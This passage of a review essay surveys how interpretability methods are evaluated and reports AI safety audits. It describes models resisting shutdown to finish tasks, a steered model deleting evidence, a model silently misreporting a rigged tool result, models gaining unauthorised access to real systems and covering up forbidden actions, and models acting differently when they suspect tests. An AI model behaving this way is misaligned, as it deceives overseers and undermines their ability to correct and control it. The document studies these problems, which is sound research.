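To find out whether the suspicion affected behaviour, the researchers repeated the tests while steering the model's activations, at every token, against directions related to fiction or testing. They chose 14 directions, ten of which were autoencoder features. The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts. For example, they got a direction for "testing" by comparing a prompt that described an AI undergoing testing with one that described an AI having a conversation.

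| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a temptation (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking company techniques to students, and it learns of a gap in the logging that would let it delete the evidence. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may therefore have originally refused partly because it suspected a test.

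### Whether the steering caused the misbehaviour

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can damage it, and it may then misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misaligned actions. The control is less exact for the directions from prompt pairs, because their strengths varied. In the file-deletion example, the steered model did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic accepts that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning.

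The comparison with random features also can't rule out that a direction for "testing" contains some of what makes the model behave ethically. Subtracting the direction would then remove both, and the resulting misbehaviour would not show what the model does when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics. But the texts that activate a feature only partly indicate what it does in the model, as earlier work on neuron descriptions showed.

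The highest rate of misbehaviour, 8 to 9%, came from the most effective of 14 directions, at a strength the researchers had tuned for the greatest effect that left the text coherent. This shows that steering can bring out misbehaviour, but it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Google DeepMind nevertheless described the audit as revealing misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%" and concluded that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

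Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement over earlier models. The research-sabotage test supports this, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did even with steering. But in the scenarios with a temptation, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time, only two or three scenarios in 100 more than Sonnet 4.5 in its worst steered result, and that difference could easily be chance. When steering caused misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions or suggestions rather than pursuing goals of its own.

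The audit was useful because it gave Anthropic a specific reason to trust some of its safety tests less, even without identifying a circuit or fully explaining the model. Google DeepMind points out that the best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that autoencoder features did no better. The autoencoder did help draw the researchers' attention to evaluation awareness, although the model's own remarks had also done so.

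### Explaining shutdown resistance from the model's reasoning

Sometimes a model's written reasoning is enough to explain a worrying result. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly by reading the model's reasoning and editing its prompt.

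The model had to fetch maths problems one at a time with a command and submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, a message said that using the command again would shut the model down, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to use the command.

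| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |

Saving its work or looking at a file also counted as non-compliance, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the non-compliant runs of the second version, the model always reasoned that it needed to complete its task or at least avoid losing progress. This suggested that clearer priorities would solve the problem, and instructions that clarified them produced full compliance in this model and in two OpenAI models. All three models also complied every time under the original instructions when the shutdown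 message came only after the maths was finished.

Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what safety researchers worry about, because the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. On this view, the clearer prompt overrode the reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that this differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which the experiment provided no evidence. They mostly disagree about what the behaviour implies for future models, which this experiment can't settle.

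The prompt edits also don't always prevent resistance. Palisade's clarified instructions did not eliminate it, and when Google DeepMind tried them, they were less effective than DeepMind's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that the behaviour depends on how clear the instruction is and where it appears.

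Reading a model's reasoning and editing its prompt is still a strong baseline. To justify a more complicated method, researchers would have to show that it reveals something these steps miss. Unspoken suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 is a good candidate, because by definition the model's text doesn't mention it.

### Natural language autoencoders under four criteria

Natural language autoencoders are meant to reveal this kind of unspoken information by describing activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in four ways, so their results show how far different criteria agree about a single tool.

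They first measured reconstruction:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A tool that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained the tool on summaries of text written by Claude, after which it scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training to improve reconstruction raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, the score sometimes rose while the descriptions became garbled, so a good score doesn't guarantee a readable description. To check whether the two halves of the tool had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly.

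The second criterion was informativeness. The researchers built five tests in which they could predict some of the information in an activation, then checked whether the descriptions contained it. Results improved with training, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one test). The version for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the versions for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the models may explain this, but the result is another reason not to rank such tools by reconstruction alone.

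The descriptions also contain false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, and false statements did not become rarer as reconstruction improved. Statements are more reliable when they concern the general subject rather than specific details, and when they recur at several nearby tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they have no way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

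In the third test, agents investigated a model with a planted flaw, the reward-hacking version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Agents that could search the part of the training data containing the planted documents did well without the new tool, and adding it did not help.

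The scoring may have favoured the tool somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decided that an earlier marking scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to correct this. They then adjusted the scheme until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports. The change is reasonable, since an investigator can find a flaw without finding the document that caused it, but people who had not developed the tool would have been better placed to make the change.

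The fourth test was the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the behaviour. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is unusually good evidence for a natural flaw, because anyone with access to the training data can check it without trusting the tool.

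In another case, the researchers could check only part of an explanation. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers thought it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect an answer, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer beforehand, but did not test whether it intended to deceive.

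The tool also found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports them in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check these measurements, the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The measured awareness generally rose or fell as expected.

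The researchers counted a run if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test, so choosing more tokens would have raised the percentages. On a blackmail test, the tool also detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

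### What searches for incidents missed

Published cases tend to be those where a tool found something, and a flaw that a tool misses in a real model comes to light only if somebody finds it another way. This happened during one of Anthropic's investigations in 2026, although the search that missed something covered transcripts, not activations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had an AI agent scan about 141,000 transcripts from tests where this could have happened, and the agent found three incidents.

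The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, much like finding planted flaws, but it doesn't show how well the search would detect a different kind of incident.

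In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what this reveals about the model's alignment. This is hard to judge partly because the same action means something different if the model believed its targets were simulated. Evidence from the model's internals could help, but a measure that is reliable only for comparing tests can't establish what a model believed in a particular run.

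### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Anthropic based this argument on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, how it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability can contribute to such an assessment, as it did for Opus 4.6. Anthropic listed as one of the argument's limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

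Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. On these terms, outsiders can judge whether the argument follows from the evidence Anthropic describes, but they can't check the evidence itself.

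Outsiders have sometimes had better access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. There, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

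Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and versions of their tool for open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6 without access to its activations. Even behavioural results can be hard to reproduce. In one experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.6 in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. They report that this result does not seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

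In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that access alone would not be enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, such a claim could have specified in advance the steering direction, its strength and the rate of misbehaviour that would count as a failure.

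## Where the criteria came from, according to paper counts and histories

The lack of settled methods that Cotra describes affects all of interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that researchers still score different methods on incompatible measures and often leave out comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations, single neurons or tests of behaviour alone. Researchers seldom write down why they preferred one criterion to another, so the evidence about their choices is mostly indirect. It comes from counts of what papers measure, surveys of the people who write and use them, and histories of the field.

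### What papers measure

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Nauta and colleagues, covers 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve prominent computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Only about 5% tested explanations on experts in the intended field of use.

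Over those years, the share of papers offering only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with measurements rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Of the papers that measured something, 73 measured only one property, often plausibility.

Two later counts give very different figures for user studies:

| Count | Papers | How the researchers classified them | Share that tested explanations on people |
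|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014 to 2020 | By reading them | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in the Scopus database | By a keyword search, then reading 253 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine learning conferences, 2023 and 2024 | By putting questions to a language model | 11% |

The lowest figure, 0.7%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and found that 128 of these had tested an explanation method on people. A paper that mentioned its experiment only in the main text counted as having none. Their search phrases also left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. Suh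 and colleagues point out that the share would be only 7% even if the true number were ten times higher.

They also found problems in the 128 papers that did test explanations on people. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. According to the model, 11% of the papers included a user study, but this figure is rough because the researchers disagreed with about the same share of the answers they checked. It also does not show that user studies became rarer after 2020, because the two counts cover different conferences and kinds of paper. The larger figures are more informative. According to the model, 77%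 of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate twelve criteria for explanations from 1 to 5 for several uses of AI. Faithfulness ranked first, with an average of 4.31, and agreement with what the person already knows, which is close to plausibility, ranked tenth, with 3.46. For auditing a model, faithfulness rose to 4.66 and agreement with prior knowledge fell to 3.27, while completeness moved from seventh to third.

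Up to 2020, then, researchers often measured plausibility, which people in this survey considered one of the least important properties. They probably did so because plausibility is easy to measure, although neither study tested this. People in the survey ranked being open about an explanation's limits second and conveying the model's uncertainty third. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation conveys uncertainty. The survey was small and recorded opinions, so it can't show which criteria lead to better decisions.

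Casper, who led the trojan experiments on image classifiers, made a harsher criticism in 2023, based on only four papers. These were all the papers with "interpretability" in the title accepted at the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Casper judged that none of them tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. One described its feature attributions as "obviously better" than the alternatives.

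Four papers judged by one critic cannot show how common the problem is, but Casper's account of how weak evaluation persists is more useful. Without a shared test, authors devise their own and can pick one that favours their method. Some report the quantity they trained the method to optimise, as largely happened later with reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders. Presenting the best examples also encourages methods that work well in the best case, whereas safety depends on the average or worst case. Casper admitted relying on weak stand-ins in earlier work.

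### Whether other researchers use the results

A badly evaluated explanation could still be useful. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in citations. They started with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, and added the papers that these cited or that cited them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability.

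Researchers often cited interpretability papers, mostly in papers on other subjects. But they usually cited the most influential ones as background, without using their methods or comparing results with them. According to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Of the papers on other subjects that leading interpretability work did strongly influence, about a third proposed new methods. Most people surveyed thought progress in language processing would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

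Mosbach and colleagues saw these findings as very positive. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that the field's influence is "predominantly conceptual". Mosbach and Geva co-wrote both papers, so this is probably a difference of emphasis. Both readings fit the data, which show that many researchers know about interpretability findings but that the most influential models and methods mostly draw little on them.

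The study provides less evidence about circuits and sparse autoencoders than its size suggests. Its definition of interpretability covers almost any work that deepens understanding of language models, including datasets for measuring stereotypes. The study also left out machine learning conferences, forums and company websites, where much of the work on circuits and autoencoders appeared.

Orgad and colleagues add a figure from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This isn't an estimate for the whole field. The share elsewhere might be higher, since people who submit to such a workshop have probably thought about practical uses. But the figure may also overstate the problem, because one dissatisfied reviewer was enough for a paper to count, and reviewers at this workshop had a particular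 reason to look for this fault.

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives. They argue that conferences accept new methods without asking for a demonstration of their use, and that reviewers may dismiss practical applications as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method must improve a score on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no equivalent requirement. The finding that 77% of papers propose new methods fits this argument but doesn't prove that incentives are responsible, since researchers may simply enjoy inventing methods.

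Custom also affects which methods people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 52.9% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind the method, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

### Two communities and their venues

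Researchers who study language models come from two communities with different histories. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how these formed.

The older community comes from academic language research. From about 2016, its members studied what neural networks had learned about grammar, often by training probes on the networks' activations. They published at peer-reviewed conferences, held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and gained their own section at the ACL conference in 2020. They encountered some of the same problems as later researchers. Studies from 2018 and 2019 found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Heap and colleagues reported a similar finding about sparse autoencoders in 2025.

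The second community grew out of work on images. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which had come under growing criticism. The first series of articles on circuits appeared in the journal *Distill*, although Saphra and Wiegreffe describe them as blog posts. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and continued the series on their own website as the Transformer Circuits Thread. In 2021 they turned to language models, which the academic community had been studying for years.

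Many who joined them came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in online chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publication because it might help others build more dangerous models.

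Conference reviewers read a paper before it is published, whereas forum readers criticize work in public after it is posted, and their comments can be unusually frank. In one forum comment, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing admitted not knowing what its scores meant.

The Transformer Circuits Thread includes both long reports and informal *Circuits Updates*. At the start of the May 2026 edition, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. This is a fair way to share early results, but other researchers may cite them without repeating the warning.

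Peer review does not guarantee good evaluation either. Nauta and colleagues examined only papers accepted at prominent conferences, and a third of those papers offered anecdotes alone as evidence.

Reputation matters when researchers share work without formal review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They noted that the community relied heavily on trust and saw a risk that its members would think too much alike. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe something similar in interpretability, where Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 led to a flurry of further work. Researchers who build on a prominent report probably tend to adopt its measures too, since that makes their results easier to compare,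 though nobody seems to have tested this.

Because of the separation, newcomers also sometimes repeated earlier work or missed better baselines. A popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the academic side of this divide (Wiegreffe also co-wrote the reply in the dispute over attention), but they discussed their account with Olah and Neel Nanda. They credit the newer community with the field's popularity and say the two communities were increasingly mixed by 2024. Academics had begun to call their own work "mechanistic", partly because students and funders were looking for it.

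### The origin of each criterion

The table compares the reason for each criterion with what probably helped it spread. A criterion has a link to safety if researchers named a safety decision, or a dangerous property of a model, that the test would bear on. A general hope that understanding models will make them safer does not count. The last two columns are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

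| Criterion | Reason for introducing it | What probably helped it spread | Direct link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of extracted rules | Researchers found comprehensibility hard to measure | Counting rules costs almost nothing | No |
| Overlap with evidence marked by people | New methods could be tested without new volunteers | A program can rank any number of methods | No |
| Deletion and randomisation tests | A convincing explanation may not describe the model | The tests are cheap and need no participants | No |
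| Circuit faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Researchers needed to know whether a circuit was missing parts or had too many | Small public models and tasks with one-word answers | Weak |
| Reconstruction scores | There was no list of a model's true features to check against | The scores rank designs without any labels | Weak |
| Useful tasks with baselines | Good reconstruction had not led to useful features | Shared benchmarks, and disappointment with earlier scores | Sometimes, as in detecting harmful requests |
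| Planted flaws | Researchers needed cases with a known answer | AI agents can repeat the search many times | Yes, in auditing games about hidden goals |
| Audits of released models | A developer had to judge a model before release | Few people outside the developers have the access required | Yes |

Nauta and colleagues collect arguments from earlier papers for testing explanations without human participants. User studies are slow and expensive, their results are hard to replicate, and the crowdwork platforms that supply participants often pay badly. Slight changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of explanations, far more than people could judge. The validity of user studies is also in question, because people tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, and a method can score worse for describing the model accurately. Deletion tests therefore appealed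 to researchers because they were cheap and seemed to measure how accurately an explanation described the model.

For circuits, the choice of task probably mattered as much as the choice of score. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies examine how small models predict a single token, although people mostly use language models to write longer texts. The "Mary and John" task suits this approach because comparing the scores of two names gives a single measure of success. A single measure of whether a model is inclined to deceive people is much harder to find. Orgad and colleagues also point out that most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights. Developers often keep the weights of the most concerning models private, so outside researchers have to work on other models.

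Cost also appears in an account of how sparse autoencoders became popular. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write that experiments on a model's internals require many runs and people to label the results. In their view, this expense helped pave the way for methods such as autoencoders, which learn features without labels. They distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. For the newsgroup network, these might be:

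1. **Association.** The header unit tends to be active on posts that the network labels as atheist.
2. **Intervention.** Switching the unit off makes the network give that label less often.
3. **Counterfactual.** The network would have labelled this particular post as Christian if the unit had been off.

Researchers typically test a language model's description of a feature by checking whether it predicts when the feature is active. This test supports only claims about when the feature is active, but Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often write as if they had shown what the feature does.

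An experiment by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* shows how large the difference can be. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature would change the model's answer to a certain prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features by how likely each was to have this effect. The score gives the position of the correct feature, where 0 means it always came first and 0.5 is what guessing would give:

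| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| The texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly makes more likely | 0.446 |
| The texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, but here using those texts was hardly better than guessing. There were only ten groups, chosen to be difficult, so the texts may well be more informative for ordinary features. Still, this kind of evidence became standard because it is easy to collect, and it can fail to answer the question that someone who wants to control a model needs answered.

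A link to safety is not enough to make a criterion popular. Causal scrubbing came from an AI safety organisation, but the test is laborious and few researchers adopted it. The Alignment Research Center's criterion also has a clear safety purpose, but so far it can be met only for very small or untrained networks.

Planted flaws are an exception, because they have a direct safety use and, now that agents can do the searching, give researchers a score that is fairly easy to compute. The score still depends on which flaws researchers choose to plant.

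### When a convenient criterion is good enough

A criterion that became popular because it was easy to apply may still measure the right thing. Randomising a network's weights takes little effort and needs no participants, yet it revealed that some saliency maps barely depended on what the network had learned. Some of the human experiments that Suh and colleagues examined took more work but showed little, because the researchers only asked whether people found a method explainable. When a test takes little effort, researchers can also try it on many more models and flaws, so the results are less likely to depend on a few unusual cases.

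How a measure was chosen matters mainly because it can show what researchers may have neglected to check. If they chose it because it suited their purpose, they probably had some reason to think it was valid, but if they chose it because it was easy or because everyone else used it, they may never have compared it with what they cared about. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for this comparison in 2017.

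The few comparisons researchers have made were informative. Karvonen and colleagues compared reconstruction scores with other measures and found that the best reconstruction did not always come with the best features. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that simulatability tests were a limited guide to whether explanations would help people with real tasks. Without that check, the tests might have seemed reliable because they involve human participants and sound sensible.

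Moshkovitz and colleagues want to make this kind of comparison routine. They would treat the value of short or stable explanations as a hypothesis about a particular task, test it with people, and then measure those properties instead of running further tests with people where the measure has proved reliable. For the newsgroup classifier, a researcher could take ten explanation methods, record how many moderators reject the faulty model with the help of each, and calculate each method's comprehensiveness score from deletion tests. If the two measures rank the methods similarly, the researcher could use comprehensiveness to screen the next fifty. The researcher would still need to repeat the experiment with moderators from time to time, because developers who optimise for comprehensiveness may find ways to raise it that don't help anyone.

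This procedure is harder to apply to the most serious safety problems. Moderators can reject a faulty classifier today, but researchers can't yet observe how well a method would catch a hidden goal in a future model that is better at concealing it. They can compare an easily computed score with success at finding planted flaws, or the few natural flaws that other evidence has confirmed. But they would still be assuming that the score stays reliable for more capable models, and they need to state that assumption and retest it as models change.

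## The turn to useful tasks and the case for full understanding

Within three weeks in December 2025, researchers published three proposals for what interpretability should aim at. Google DeepMind's team wanted to judge interpretability research by tasks that matter for safety. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the older aim of fully understanding how a network works. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, suggested that researchers train AI assistants to understand networks for them. All three hoped to make AI safer, so their proposals can be compared against what safety work would need.

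### What safety work might ask of a test

A safety researcher might want a test of an interpretability method to meet four requirements:

- *It rewards finding problems that nobody specified.* A method that can only confirm a suspicion would not have helped an owner of the newsgroup network who had never thought about message headers.
- *It limits how much the method could have missed.* As the Alignment Research Center's example showed, 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million inputs. At a billion requests a day, that failure would happen about 1,000 times a day.
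- *The result holds up when developers train a model against the tool.* Training that penalises whatever a tool detects may teach the model to avoid detection.
- *The result carries over to future models.* The models that worry safety researchers most don't exist yet.

Training a model against an interpretability tool is a problem because success and failure can look the same. Suppose a probe flags 18 of a model's 20 deceptive answers, and developers train the model to avoid whatever the probe flags. Once the probe stops flagging answers, the model may have become honest, or it may now deceive people only in ways that the probe misses.

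Developers can create this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing so with models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research thinks the main harm so far is that people have somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous. But a company that plans to rely on safety tests during very rapid AI progress needs those tests to be accurate.

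### Judging work by proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Such goals usually concern future models, so researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change researchers' minds about progress towards the goal. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error does not qualify, because the team sees no clear safety goal that this error tracks.

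| Goal for future models | Proxy task today | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently in tests | Suppress this behaviour in a model that already shows it | The intervention may itself cause misbehaviour |
| Identify hidden goals | Train a goal into a model and see whether others find it | In Marks and colleagues' game, some solutions amounted to searching the training data |
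| Detect deception | Detect lies in natural settings, such as when a model is asked about tests it faked | It is hard to establish that the model meant to deceive |
| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data | The researchers know what the cue is |

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on the misleading cue. Their problem would resemble the newsgroup network's if every atheist post had contained "Posting" and nobody could collect posts without it. After several ideas failed, they found they could remove directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. They changed the datasets during the project but kept the same task, so they could tell when an idea wasn't working.

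A proxy task can also be a prediction that tests whether researchers understand something. If a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply. The team prefers predictions about behaviour to claims in interpretability's own terms. For example, a steering direction that increases a model's rate of blackmail would convince the team more than evidence that an autoencoder feature for tests is "causally meaningful".

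The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning. Complicated methods have more settings to choose and more places for bugs, which is a particular problem with large models. The team used to think that examining a model's internals was inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs, but now believes that both can mislead.

### Actionability as a standard

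Orgad and colleagues propose a broader standard, which they call actionability. Interpretability work is actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform actions with a purpose outside interpretability. They define an action as a human decision that nobody would have made without the insight. Showing this requires knowing what people would have done otherwise, so their checklist includes whether a method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning.

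They rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action, and validation is how well they have shown that it helps. They place Wang and colleagues' work on the "Mary and John" circuit low on both scales, but insist that such exploratory work is essential. Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit rates high on both. A study that extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players also rates high on both, which shows that the action doesn't have to concern safety.

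One advantage of this standard is that a successful action gives some evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than the method of analysis. But an action can succeed even if the explanation is wrong. Suppose an explanation blames "Host" when the newsgroup network relies on "Posting". The owner strips all message headers, which removes both words, and retrains the network. Tests on a new forum would confirm that this concrete action helped, although the explanation was false. A different false explanation might lead the owner to remove only "Host", which would achieve nothing.

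Showing that a method is actionable or succeeds on a proxy task does not establish how much it might have missed. Fixing one fault, for example, reveals little about how many remain. Orgad and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. Fully establishing alignment demands much more of a method than enabling a useful decision does.

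### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long focused on breaking models into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't express and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

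One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and the text it wrote may not reveal that.

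These developments strengthen the case for useful tasks, since there are now more real incidents to explain. They also weaken one of the simple methods that Google DeepMind's team likes to try first, which is reading the model's written reasoning. In the team's shutdown experiment, that reasoning made the model's motives fairly obvious. If future models write down less, researchers will need to examine activations more often, which fits the team's advice to use complicated methods once simple ones have failed.

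Lindsey's team also plans its work less than Google DeepMind recommends. According to Google DeepMind, the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. The two teams therefore agree more about what should count as success than about how to achieve it.

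### The case for full understanding

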